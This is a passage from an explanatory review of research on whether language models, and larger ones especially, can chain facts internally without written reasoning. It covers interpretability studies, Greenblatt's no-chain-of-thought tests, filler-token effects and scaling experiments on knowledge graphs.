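If failures occur because the bridge is identified too late, a larger model may not avoid them. In Llama 3 70B, which has 80 layers, the bridge became readable at layer 27.1 on average, about a third of the way up. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it became readable slightly more than a quarter of the way up. That leaves about 53 layers in the larger model and 23 in the smaller one. The extra layers help only if they can look up the second fact, and the study did not compare where models of different sizes store their facts. Back-patching repaired more failures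 in the larger model, so late identification may be just as common there, though the larger model also had over six times as many pairs of layers to try.

### Answers that appear before the bridge

The timing explanation assumes that a model works through a chain in order. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found many cases that don't fit. The study applied Patchscopes to GPT-J 6B and Llama 3 8B on two- to four-hop questions from the MQuAKE dataset. On four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer was readable at the last token by layer 4.2 on average. The first bridge entity, which a model working in order would need well before the answer, was not readable at the question's subject until layer 5.6.

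In layer-order inversion, the answer becomes readable at an earlier layer than the first bridge. Among cases in Llama 3 where both were readable, this happened in 37% of two-hop cases, 46% of three-hop cases and 70% of four-hop cases. The main text reports no inversion on two-hop questions, but that holds only for the averages, which put the bridge at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1.

The averages are also fragile. Readings from the earliest layers are noisy, because a model that can barely interpret a hidden state may name a common country or city that happens to be correct. One filter for this noise reduced Llama 3's lead on four-hop questions from 1.4 layers to 0.2. In GPT-J, the unfiltered four-hop averages were in the normal order, with the bridge at layer 5.4 and the answer at layer 9.5.

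Liu and colleagues explain the inversion by comparing it to intuition, in which the wording of a question can bring up a likely answer before the model has worked through the chain. It could equally be a shortcut, as the study's success rates suggest. When Llama 3 knew all the single facts, it correctly answered 59% of the two-hop questions and 41% of the four-hop ones. A four-hop question requires three joins between facts. If each join succeeded 59% of the time, independently of the others, the model would answer only about 21% of the four-hop questions correctly. It probably reached some of its correct answers without completing every step.

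To test whether the early answer mattered, the researchers replaced single activations in a normal run with those from a run with noise added to the question's subject, and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, replacing early-layer activations at the last few tokens lowered the probability more than replacing activations at the subject, while in Llama 3 it lowered it much less.

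Producing an answer without intermediate steps is close to what people usually mean by association. If larger models linked more distant concepts this way, we would expect stronger models to rely on it more. Llama 3, the stronger of the two models, relied on it less. But the models come from different families and are almost the same size, so the comparison provides little evidence about the effect of size.

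### Do deeper models take more internal steps?

The number of layers limits how many steps a model can take without writing them out. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of this research, also concludes this. Larger models usually have more layers, so they may be able to take more steps. But in Qwen 2.5, a family of open models, the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters both have 28 layers, so any difference in how many steps they can take must have another cause.

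In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) examined whether models use their extra layers. They ran four kinds of test, mostly on Llama 3.1 70B.

Researchers first measured how much each layer changes the hidden state. The change dropped sharply around the middle of the network and stayed small until the last few layers. They then skipped layers one at a time. Skipping a layer in the first half disrupted the processing of later tokens, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on it. The second half seemed to be adjusting the prediction for the current token, not producing intermediate results that the model could reuse.

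The test closest to the claim used MQuAKE. For each question, the researchers calculated a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's influence:

depth score = Σ (l × eₗ) / Σ eₗ

Here eₗ is the influence of layer l on the processing of later tokens. If questions with more hops required more layers, the score should rise with the number of hops. It stayed flat, both with more hops and with harder mathematics problems. Each level had only 20 questions, so the test could have missed a small increase.

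For the fourth test, Csordás and colleagues compared the 28-layer Qwen 2.5 1.5B with the 48-layer Qwen 2.5 14B. For every pairing of a layer from each model, they fitted a linear formula that predicts the larger model's hidden state from the smaller one's. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, so a layer halfway up the larger model was easiest to predict from one about halfway up the smaller model. If the larger model used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, those layers should have had no good match in the smaller model. They conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers, in smaller steps.

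If that is right, extra depth doesn't let a model make extra hops. But the depth score measures only influence on later tokens, and Biran and colleagues found that the second hop happens at the last token of the question, in the middle and upper layers. A hop there could change the next token, which is the answer, without changing the depth score. Csordás and colleagues found that late layers matter as much as early ones for the current token's prediction. The linear maps are also inconclusive. They show which layers resemble each other most, but a larger model could still combine more facts within layers that mostly resemble those of a smaller one.

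In a follow-up covering four sizes of Qwen 2.5, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) looked for the layer at which a model switches from building up its hidden state to refining it. By one measure, the switch came between layers 16 and 20 in the instruction-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters and between layers 43 and 46 in the one with 32 billion, roughly two-thirds of the way up in both. The larger model thus has more than twice as many layers before the switch, but it didn't use more of them for competition mathematics than for simple sentence completion. Other measures were erratic. By one, the switch in a small model came at layer 1 on one dataset and layer 24 on another, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge some instability.

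Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) got a partly different result in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, using a task that avoids the blind spot. The models read a short family story, such as one in which Michael has a son, John, and John has a sister, Elizabeth. They then had to complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with a single word. Completing the sentence took 2 to 10 hops, depending on the story, and the models ranged from 120 million to 14 billion parameters.

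In several of the largest models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, the right answers became readable several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference, but they also answered poorly, so there were fewer right answers to detect. The researchers also copied hidden states between versions of a story that differed in one relationship, and these tests suggested that models generally use more layers to gather information as the chain gets longer. Curth and colleagues call the evidence from ordinary pretrained models limited.

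The family stories contain all the facts, so they test whether a model can combine facts without having to recall them. Even when all the facts are in the prompt, a fairly large model can fail at a second hop. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes models with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, that had to give a person's birth year from a short prompt. When the prompt stated the year, every model scored at least 99.1%. When the prompt instead gave another person's birth year and said that the two were born in the same year, most models stayed close to random guessing.

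### Planning one word ahead

The best evidence that larger models make more use of an unwritten concept comes from a grammar task. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) gave Qwen 3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters sentence openings such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and the choice of "an" over "a" depends on a word the model hasn't written yet. In this small two-step problem, the description leads to "accountant", which serves as the bridge entity, and "accountant" leads to "an".

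All the models handled nouns that take "a", the more common article. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters wrote "a" every time. Those with 4 and 8 billion got some of the "an" cases right, and the 14-billion-parameter model got more than 80% of them right.

Better recall could explain part of this, because the smaller models were also worse at producing the intended noun when the researchers supplied the right article. A second task largely rules out that explanation. The models read that there were 5 dogs and that 4 left, and had to continue with "is" or "are". The small models chose "are", writing, for example, "there are 1 dog". They got the number right but had not used it to choose the verb. Models with 8 billion or more parameters chose correctly every time. The small models might finish the subtraction only after writing the verb, which would be another case of a bridge that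 comes too late.

Hanna and Ameisen then tested whether the models used the planned word. They broke each layer's activity down into features, each of which tends to respond to one concept, and found features for words like "accountant" before the article. In cases that a model got right, setting those features to zero made it less likely to write "an". In cases that it got wrong, multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting the same number of randomly chosen features didn't help. Boosting the relevant features also worked in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, so those models already had part of the mechanism. When these smaller models failed, far fewer of the relevant features were active than when they succeeded.

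The "accountant" feature influenced "an" mostly through other features, including ones for saying "a" or "an". When the researchers repeated the test while holding all the other features fixed, the effects became much weaker. This excludes the simpler explanation that the feature mainly raises the probability of "an" directly because the two words often appear together.

This is good evidence that an unwritten middle step has more influence on the output of larger models. But it is little evidence that they link more distant concepts, because financial records and accountants are very closely related and the plan extends only one word ahead. The mechanism is also inconsistent. In Spanish, where the models had to choose between "el" and "la", none got more than 60% of the "la" cases right, and changing the features had little effect.

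Rhyming couplets require a longer plan. A poet who wants to end a line on "rabbit" has to choose the earlier words so that "rabbit" fits. Given the first line of a couplet, Qwen 3 14B wrote a second line that rhymed about 60% of the time. The researchers suppressed the features for the original rhyme and boosted those for a different one. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, so the features influenced the last word.

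However, the words before the new rhyme did not prepare for it. When the researchers removed the last word from the altered and original lines and asked the model to finish both with the new rhyme, it succeeded about equally often. The models apparently represented the target sound but didn't adapt the rest of the line to it. When the researchers boosted features for particular words in ordinary prose, larger models more often adapted the sentence to fit, for example by writing "had a recurring dream" when pushed toward "dream". Even at 14 billion parameters, only about 10% of the outputs contained the boosted word, stayed coherent and adapted the text before it.

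### A readable concept may go unused

Being able to read a concept from a model's hidden state doesn't show that the model used it. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by asking models to continue a story with a sentence that introduces a new animal. They trained a small classifier to predict the animal from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. For Llama 3 8B, the classifier did well, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 0.6 to 0.7 at nearly every layer. They then replaced all the hidden states at that token with those from a prompt that had led to a different animal. The models switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases, and usually the animal didn't change at all, so the classifier's success didn't predict the effect of changing the hidden states. This doesn't prove that the models ignored the information everywhere, because they may have had copies of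 it at other tokens.

Biran and colleagues also found that the bridge entity was readable in Llama 3 8B as often when the model answered wrongly as when it answered correctly (46% of questions in each case). Across the six models, the right final answer was readable at the last token in 33% to 65% of the questions they got wrong. In Curth and colleagues' study, Phi-4-Reasoning had the right answer in its middle layers for up to half of the 10-hop stories but gave it only 10% of the time, possibly because the prompts didn't use the format it was trained to expect.

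Patchscopes has a further weakness. After the researchers copy a hidden state into the second prompt, the model processes it through more layers before writing a description, and it may partly work out there, rather than in the original run, that "the performer of Imagine" is Lennon. If so, a bridge becomes readable once the hidden state contains enough information to identify it, which may be before the original run has identified it. The timing explanation and layer-order inversion both depend on the layer at which a bridge becomes readable.

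All seven of the studies below change the network's computation at some point, but several of their best-known results come from reading alone.

| Study | Results from reading | Results from changing the computation |
|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | First hop | Second hop, by nudging a hidden state |
| Biran and colleagues | Layers at which bridge and answer appear | Back-patching; blocking the flow between tokens |
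| Liu and colleagues | Layer-order inversion | Influence of early layers, by adding noise |
| Csordás and colleagues | Size of each layer's contribution; linear maps | Effect of skipped layers; depth score |
| Hu and colleagues | Layer at which refinement begins | Effect of skipped layers |
| Curth and colleagues | Layer at which right answers appear | Gathering of information, by swapping hidden states |
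| Hanna and Ameisen | Prediction of the coming animal | Choice of article and rhyme, by changing features |

Only Yang and colleagues, and Hanna and Ameisen, altered an unwritten middle concept and compared the effect on the output across several sizes of one model family. Yang and colleagues found the effect no more often in larger Llama 2 models. Hanna and Ameisen found that larger Qwen 3 models were better at choosing between "a" and "an", and that the word the models planned to put after the article helped them choose. The studies used different measures, one counting only the direction of a change and the other its size, and their models are about two years apart. The difference in tasks may matter most, because a model constantly has to choose between "a" and "an" during training but rarely has to name the mother of a song's singer. Hanna and Ameisen likewise suggest that models learn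 common and important kinds of planning first, so the improvement in Qwen 3 may not extend to concepts that a model seldom has to connect.

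## Frontier models answering without written reasoning

Outsiders can't read the hidden states of the strongest commercial models, so they have to judge latent reasoning by the models' answers. The questions must have no easy shortcut, and the model must not reason in text before it replies. Around January 2026, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt published a test that aimed to meet both conditions. Gemini 3 Pro scored 60% on the test's two-hop questions.

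### Chains of unrelated facts

Most of Greenblatt's questions use a number to link otherwise unrelated facts. The number might be an element's atomic number, the age at which a famous person died, or how many seats a state has in the US House of Representatives. The next hop uses it to identify an element, a US state (by the order in which the states joined the union) or a prize winner (by adding the number to 1900 to get the year). Further hops can go from a state to its motto, flower or number of counties, or from a prize winner to their date of birth.

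One three-hop question asks for the motto of the US state whose place in the order of joining the Union equals the atomic number of selenium. Selenium is element 34, Kansas was the 34th state, and its motto is "Ad astra per aspera". Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly. It probably did not link selenium directly to the motto, because almost nobody has a reason to write about the two together. But it could have gone from 34 to the motto without using Kansas, because an encyclopedia article on the state will usually give both its place in the order and its motto.

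Greenblatt chose question types with many possible answers, so that always giving the most common one would be right less than 5% of the time. The questions also avoid phrases that point straight to what they describe. For example, "the 17th US president" is such a common way to introduce Andrew Johnson that working out who it means hardly counts as a hop. Greenblatt did not search training documents, as was done for SOCRATES, so the case that models aren't using shortcuts depends on how unrelated the facts are. The test uses only facts that models learned in ordinary training, because models are much worse at combining facts learned later through fine-tuning.

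A model had to reply with only the answer. The reply counted as wrong if the model wrote anything else first, apart from a stock opening such as "Answer:".

| Model | Two hops | Two hops with filler | Three hops | Three hops with filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 17% | 31% | 5% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46% | 60% | 18% | 34% |

The filler was a count from 1 to 300 between the question and the answer. OpenAI's much older GPT-4 correctly answered 9.7% of the two-hop questions and 3.9% of the three-hop ones, and the three-hop score was no better than guessing. On four-hop questions, every model was at or near chance.

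With filler, Gemini 3 Pro's scores for two and three hops fit a constant chance of failure at each join between facts. If it makes one join 60% of the time, it should make the two joins in a three-hop question about 36% of the time, close to the measured 34%. It should then make the three joins in a four-hop question about 22% of the time, but it did far worse. The model could be running out of layers after three hops, or the four-hop questions could use harder facts. All of Greenblatt's published examples go through a birthday or a count of counties, which few people need to know.

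When Claude Opus 4.5 could reason in writing, it answered 96.8% of the questions correctly, and it got 99.7% of the single hops right. It clearly knew the facts, so its failures without written reasoning come from difficulty combining them. Greenblatt reports no such check for GPT-4. The scores are shares of all questions, not latent composability, so part of the improvement since GPT-4 may be better recall.

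Results from a second version of the test suggest that recall can matter a lot. Greenblatt kept only two-hop questions about facts that seemed better known, dropping those about prize winners, among others. Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% and Gemini 3 Pro fell from 60% to 53%, which cut Gemini's lead from 29 points to about one. Greenblatt guesses, with low confidence, that Gemini is unusually good at recalling who won which award. The solved examples in the prompt also changed, which may have affected the scores.

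### Was Gemini reasoning anyway?

Google doesn't let users turn off Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning. To get around this, Greenblatt wrote the beginning of the model's reply and sent the request through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Greenblatt counted any reply that came back with reasoning as wrong. Each prompt also included 20 solved examples, because these made Gemini much less likely to reason. But if Gemini sometimes reasoned and OpenRouter didn't pass that text on, Gemini's scores are too high.

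Greenblatt limited replies to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for hidden reasoning, and raising the limit barely changed the scores. Gemini's failure on four-hop questions also suggests that it wasn't reasoning covertly, since Opus 4.5 got more than 95% of them right when it could reason. Greenblatt put the chance of a serious overestimate at slightly under 10%. The scores could also be too low, because the workaround put Gemini in a situation unlike its training.

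### Filler tokens and repeated questions

Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's two-hop score by 14 points and nearly doubled Opus 4's. Repeating the question several times helped about as much. A comparison between models can therefore depend on the prompt. Opus 4 trails Gemini by 29 points when neither has filler, but by 15 when only Opus 4 has it.

Giving two models the same prompt doesn't solve the problem, because some models gain more from filler than others. Greenblatt's earlier post, *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, includes arithmetic scores for three Anthropic models of the same generation:

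| Model | No filler | Count to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 12.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8% | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% |

Haiku is the cheapest of the three models and Opus the most expensive, so Haiku is probably the smallest and Opus the largest. The order of their scores fits the claim that larger models do more without written reasoning. But the gap between Haiku and Opus is 34 points without filler and 46 with it, and it isn't obvious which figure to use. Arithmetic also tests calculation more than linking concepts.

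*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) found that filler did not improve the scores of two older models, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, on common question-answering and mathematics tests. In Greenblatt's tests, Claude 3 Opus was the earliest model to improve measurably with filler.

The benefit of filler seems to come from the numbers themselves, not from how the prompt describes them. The original prompt described the numbers as extra space to work on the problem, which might have acted as encouragement and changed the kind of answer the model predicts. But when Greenblatt called them "distractor tokens" instead, Opus 4.5's score on competition mathematics stayed at 51.1%, compared with 45.2% without filler.

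Brauer, Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, studied those extra positions in two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. With filler in the prompt, the position that produces the answer took less information directly from the question and more from the filler, which had taken information from the question. The researchers also replaced the stored activity at the filler positions with activity from a similar question about a different fact. With 100 dots as filler, the model then gave the other question's answer 13% of the time, so it was using information stored at the dots.

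Filler doesn't seem to give a model more steps in sequence. When DeepSeek V3 solved a chain of equations with filler, the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers as without it, but spread over more positions. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This makes sense because a filler token in an ordinary transformer goes through the same layers as any other token, and only written text lets the last layer's result go back to the first. Filler may help by giving the model more places to look up and hold facts.

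Google researchers Gekhman and Herzig (2026) found in *Thinking to recall* that meaningless text can help a model recall even a single fact. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think", repeated until the text was as long as the original. The model recalled substantially more facts than it did with reasoning turned off, though fewer than with its real reasoning. Past a certain length, more repetition helped less and less.

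This computation-buffer effect could explain Gemini 3 Pro's improvement on two-hop questions without any change in how well it links facts. Suppose the model retrieves each fact independently and answers correctly whenever it retrieves both. A rise in accuracy from 46% to 60% would then require the retrieval rate per fact to rise from 68% to 77%. Gekhman and Herzig tested a different Gemini model and used more obscure facts, so the effect here may be smaller.

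Results from Brauer and colleagues suggest the opposite for at least one task. They asked DeepSeek V3 to add two numbers it had to recall, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. When it got the sum wrong, usually both numbers were still readable at the filler positions but the sum wasn't, which suggests the model had recalled the numbers but failed to add them.

The benefit of filler doesn't simply increase with model size. On a task that asks for the last letter of a city's or element's name, DeepSeek V3 improved from 61% to 70% with filler and Kimi K2 from 69% to 75%. A Qwen 3 model with 480 billion parameters improved only from 43% to 47%, and it didn't improve on addition. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that a smaller Qwen 3 model's gain depended on the task, the type of filler and whether the prompt included solved examples.

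### Better models or larger ones?

The two-hop score without written reasoning rose from under 10% for GPT-4 to 60% for Gemini 3 Pro. We can't tell how much of this large improvement came from size, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google haven't published these models' parameter counts, and the models also differ in training data, architecture and post-training.

Opus 4.5 came out after Opus 4 and did worse on these questions, but it beat Opus 4 on competition mathematics without reasoning, by 45% to 37%. Anthropic must have changed something that improved the model's mathematics and worsened, or at least didn't improve, its ability to follow chains of facts. Greenblatt mentions that Opus 4.5 was cheaper to use. If that was because it had fewer parameters, the result would support the claim about size, but prices also depend on hardware, efficiency and what a company wants to charge.

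Even open models with published sizes can be hard to rank by size. Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 are both mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Kimi K2 has more parameters in total (1 trillion against 671 billion), but DeepSeek V3 uses more per token (about 37 billion against about 32 billion). Without filler, Kimi K2 did better than DeepSeek V3 on sums of two facts (27% against 21%) but worse on systems of equations (18% against 31%).

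### Adding facts and chaining them

In January 2023, the AI researcher Leo Gao predicted that language models would keep struggling to combine facts without chain of thought. Gao posted questions about this on Manifold, a prediction market. One was whether a model could, by 2026, add uranium's atomic number to the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died (92 + 76 = 168). Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro this question 128 times each, and both answered correctly every time.

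Gao's harder question asks for the element whose atomic number is Euler's age at death plus the number of faces on a cube. The answer is lead, because 76 + 6 = 82. Gemini 3 Pro answered correctly 80% of the time with filler and 20% without, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 never answered correctly.

Two questions are a small sample, so Greenblatt wrote many more of each kind and tried them with the prompts that suited each model.

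| Task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Add two facts | 85.7% | 89.0% |
| Add two facts and name the element with that number | 7.3% | 36.0% |

The two models are almost equally good at adding facts, so neither has much trouble recalling them. When they had to use the sum to find an element, Gemini was right about five times as often. Unlike its lead on the original two-hop questions, this lead is hard to explain by better memory for award winners. Gemini seems to be better at chaining facts, though not necessarily because of its size.

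A model can look up the two parts of a sum at the same time, but it can't look up the element until it has the sum. In DeepSeek V3, Brauer and colleagues found that the sum became readable only in late layers, just before the answer. If Opus 4.5 works similarly, the layers that could turn 82 into "lead" may already have run by the time the sum is available. Biran and colleagues proposed the same timing problem for the prompt about the wife of the singer of "Imagine".

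Small errors also matter much more in a chain than in a sum, where an answer that is off by one is still nearly right. When Greenblatt asked Gemini 3 Pro to add six facts at once, its answer was within 10 of the correct total 75% of the time, and a typical total was close to 300. In a chain, a model that is off by one on selenium's atomic number picks the 35th state, West Virginia, and gives the wrong motto.

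Links between broad concepts are probably more like sums in this respect. A model with only a vague idea of why an unstable government might favor its army can still arrive at defense spending, and the words "government" and "unrest" can both make that answer more likely at the same time. If so, models can link broad concepts that are further apart than we would expect from the near-chance scores on four-hop questions. This is a guess, since Greenblatt's questions all have exact answers.

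### Facts in the prompt and facts in memory

Greenblatt tested mostly commercial models. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open models with reasoning turned off, using two tasks that are easy to confuse.

One task uses a random network of 50 to 60 points with meaningless two-letter names, so knowledge of the world doesn't help. The prompt lists the connections, and the model answers questions about the points exactly one, two or three connections away from a given point. DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron (a model family from the chipmaker Nvidia) could name a direct neighbor 99% to 100% of the time, but a point two connections away only 9% to 40% of the time and one three connections away only 12% to 24% of the time.

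At three connections, the models did no better than guessing. Each point has three neighbors on average, so by a rough calculation a random pick would be right about 14% of the time at two connections and 25% at three.

Detkov and colleagues tested all 15 models, which ranged from 0.8 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters (a factor of 3,500), on the random networks. They report that the other 12 models followed the same pattern as these three. This is some evidence that size alone doesn't let a model take more steps. But they don't give scores by size, so the larger models could easily have done modestly better. Searching a network is also very different from linking concepts, because the model has to follow several branches at once and leave out every point that it could reach in fewer steps.

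The other task tests the claim more directly. It uses chains of one to six facts from Wikidata, a public database. A two-hop question, for example, asks what year the director of *Jaws* was born. Detkov and colleagues counted a chain only if the model could answer a separate question about each fact, so the scores from memory measure latent composability. The results cover only DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron.

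| Number of hops | Facts from memory | Facts in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% to 64% | 100% |
| 3 | not reported | 94% or more |
| 4 | at most 12% | 81% for Kimi |
| 6 | 2% to 6% | 29% for Kimi |

In the prompt version, the researchers gave every person and place an invented name so the models couldn't use what they already knew. They also mixed in 16 other chains with the same kinds of relations. The models still made every two-hop link. Greenblatt got a similar result by giving Opus 4.5 tables of all the possible facts for each hop. With the question and tables repeated, it correctly answered all the two- and three-hop questions and more than 75% of the four-hop ones.

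The same models that always combine two facts correctly when both are in the prompt fail on at least a third of the pairs they have to recall, even though they know each fact. So the number of steps isn't the main obstacle at two or three hops. Many layers can use a fact in the prompt, but a model may be able to recall a given fact only in some layers. Associations between broad concepts mostly depend on memory, so the lower scores on recalled facts are probably the better guide to them, unless the user mentions the middle steps.

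The scores from memory may be somewhat too high. Detkov and colleagues removed chains in which two non-neighboring items have a direct link in Wikidata, but ordinary text connects many things that Wikidata doesn't. Any biography of Steven Spielberg will mention both *Jaws* and his birth year, 1946. The much stricter filter in SOCRATES may partly explain its much lower scores.

The models did best on long chains when the prompt gave the facts under their real names, reaching 36% to 71% at six hops. Apparently, knowledge that is almost useless on its own can still help a model follow facts given in the prompt. Real names also bring back some shortcuts, since a model may recognize which listed answer is associated with the person in the question.

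### GPT-6 Astra

Newer models have replaced the ones in Greenblatt's test. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra don't seem to have comparable public scores, but in September 2026 Subramani compared an earlier version of Astra, GPT-6 Astra, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The study ran 24 newly written prompts at least 20 times each on both models. OpenAI's system reported no reasoning tokens for any reply, and Astra never did worse than Sol.

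Four of the prompts form a series with the same ending and progressively longer beginnings. The shortest starts from Belgrade and asks which inventor its airport honors, how many letters the inventor's surname has, and which element has that atomic number. The second describes Belgrade as the national capital farthest down the Danube instead of naming it. The third replaces the Danube with the longest river through Ulm, and the fourth replaces Ulm with Albert Einstein's birthplace.

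| Start of the question | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| The Danube | 70% | 0% |
| Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

This comes unusually close to measuring reach in steps directly, because each row adds a step to the same question. Sol's limit is about where Astra's scores start to fall. Subramani estimates that Astra can manage roughly four or five hops when some of the facts are fairly rare, and Sol two or three. But the study is informal, and the percentages come from asking the same question many times, so they measure how consistently a model answers that question, which may not be typical of other questions with the same number of hops.

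*Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, from the same month, reports that Astra got a perfect score on a task called n-hop lookup, with up to ten hops. The name suggests that the prompt supplies the facts. If so, the result belongs with the high scores for facts in the prompt and doesn't show that Astra can recall and link ten facts from memory. Filler still helped Astra on competition mathematics, where counting to 500 raised its score by about 12 points from a baseline of 77%.

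Astra's advantage may come from a change in architecture. Fortune (2026) covered reports that Astra is a looped transformer, which sends each token through the same block of layers several times before producing any text. Looping adds computation without adding parameters. Raschka, who writes about how language models work, points out that this computation happens in the hidden states, much like the computation in a larger model's extra layers.

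Subramani suggests that looping gives a model several chances to use the early layers where it retrieves facts. Biran and colleagues' back-patching did something similar by hand. According to Subramani, OpenAI attributes the improvement to a more intelligent model, not to looping. It has also said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If looping is responsible, though, one model could link more distant facts than another with the same number of parameters.

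## Models of different sizes trained on controlled facts

Commercial models differ in so many ways that comparing them can't isolate the effect of size. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by training their own models from scratch on the same text, using facts they invent or take from a database. They then know which facts each model has seen, how often, and whether any two appeared together, so they can rule out that an answer came from a stray web page. The models also have no post-training that could make them refuse to guess.

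These experiments don't control for every difference between models. Larger models usually have more layers as well as wider ones, and they may need different training settings. Training is expensive, so most of the models below have fewer than a billion parameters, and their training text is far simpler than ordinary writing.

### The smallest model that is big enough

In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained models on knowledge graphs. A knowledge graph is a database of triples, each linking two items by a relation, such as (DC, is the capital of, USA). They held some triples back and asked the models to complete them. For example, a model can work out that A is C's grandfather if it knows that A is B's father and B is C's father, and has learned the rule from other families.

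A question about someone's grandfather is closer to the claim about distant concepts than an ordinary two-hop question is. The word "grandfather" doesn't name the two steps, as "the mother of the singer" does, so the model has to work them out itself. Similarly, a question about social instability and defense spending doesn't mention governments that fear being overthrown, which could link the two.

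One of the graphs, FB15K-237, comes from Freebase, a knowledge base that Google released. It has 14,505 items, 237 kinds of relation and 310,116 triples. The researchers tried writing the triples as English sentences, but got the clearest results when they replaced every name with a random number, so that a triple became something like "1254 22 765". This kept the models from using clues in the names, such as a surname that may hint at a country. The researchers trained models of 13 sizes, from 0.3 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and tested them on 1,000 unseen triples with ten options each.

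Larger models always fit the training triples better. After long training, however, the test loss on unseen triples fell as models grew and then rose again. This loss is high when a model gives the right answer a low probability. The largest models were overfitting, meaning they learned the particular training triples rather than patterns that would have helped with new ones.

Larger models can match the best score if training stops before they overfit, so the curve doesn't show that size itself harms reasoning. Wang and colleagues therefore define the optimal model size as the smallest size whose lowest loss during training is within a small margin of the lowest loss any model achieves. They prove that the estimate of this size converges as training gets longer, provided that every smaller model clearly misses that margin.

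Repetition made overfitting more likely. In most of the later experiments, models trained for 10,000 steps on batches of 1,024 triples from a set of 100,000, so they saw each triple about 100 times. Developers of large language models usually repeat most of their text far less, so the rising side of the U is a poor guide to how those models behave.

The falling side matters more for the claim. Extra parameters improved the best score a model could reach on links it had never seen, but only up to the optimal size.

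### What determines the optimal size

Wang and colleagues generated artificial graphs to find out what sets the optimal size. They created random rules with two to four steps and added items one at a time, linking each new item preferentially to items that already had many links. They then added links that followed from the rules. They varied one property of the graph at a time.

| Change to the graph | Optimal model size | Accuracy on missing links |
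|---|---|---|
| More triples | Larger | Higher |
| More kinds of relation | Larger | Higher |
| More items | Larger | Generally lower |
| More rules | About the same | Changed |
| More triples that follow from rules | Larger, then level | Higher, then level |

They combined these properties in a measure called graph search entropy. Imagine walking through the graph at random. At every item there is some uncertainty about which item comes next and which kind of relation leads there. Graph search entropy adds up this uncertainty over all the items:

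H(G) = Nₑ × (log λ + Hʳ)

Nₑ is the number of items. Log λ is the uncertainty about the next item on the most unpredictable possible walk, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the table that records which items are linked. Hʳ is the uncertainty about the relation. Suppose an invented graph has 10,000 items, each with four outgoing links, and each of those four links has a different relation. Choosing among four equally likely options takes 2 bits, so each item contributes 2 bits for the next item and 2 for the relation, for a total of 40,000 bits.

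The optimal size grew roughly linearly with this entropy (R² = 0.85), by about 124 parameters per bit, or about 0.008 bits per parameter. The invented graph would need around 5 million parameters. FB15K-237, which was left out of the fit, had an optimal size close to the prediction.

Allen-Zhu and Li found earlier that a model can memorize about 2 bits of facts per parameter, or 250 times the graph search entropy it can handle per parameter. This doesn't show that reasoning takes 250 times as many parameters as memory, because the first figure measures the information in the facts themselves, while graph search entropy measures the unpredictability of a walk among them. Wang and colleagues also point to this difference, although they think the difficulty of reasoning explains part of the gap.

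The formula doesn't include the distance between the two ends of a missing link. A graph with twice as many items needs a larger model even if every rule still has two steps. Wang and colleagues used rules of two to four steps throughout and combined the results in one score. Their law therefore supports the idea that larger models can handle more connections, but we can't infer from it whether they can handle longer ones.

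### Storing facts twice

In *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) suggest why combining facts might take more parameters than recalling them. To answer "Who is Bob's mother's boss?", a model has to identify the mother and then look up her boss. It faces the timing problem that Biran and colleagues described unless it stores another copy of the facts about bosses in later layers.

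If 1,000 people each have 17 relations to others, there are 17,000 facts to store. Each fact takes about 10 bits, enough to pick one person out of 1,000. The estimates in the table are based on 2 bits per parameter and don't include storage for names.

| How the model answers two-hop questions | Bits needed | Parameters needed |
|---|---|---|
| Uses one copy of the facts for both hops | 170,000 | 85,000 |
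| Keeps separate copies for the two hops | 340,000 | 170,000 |
| Memorizes every two-hop answer | 2.9 million | 1.4 million |

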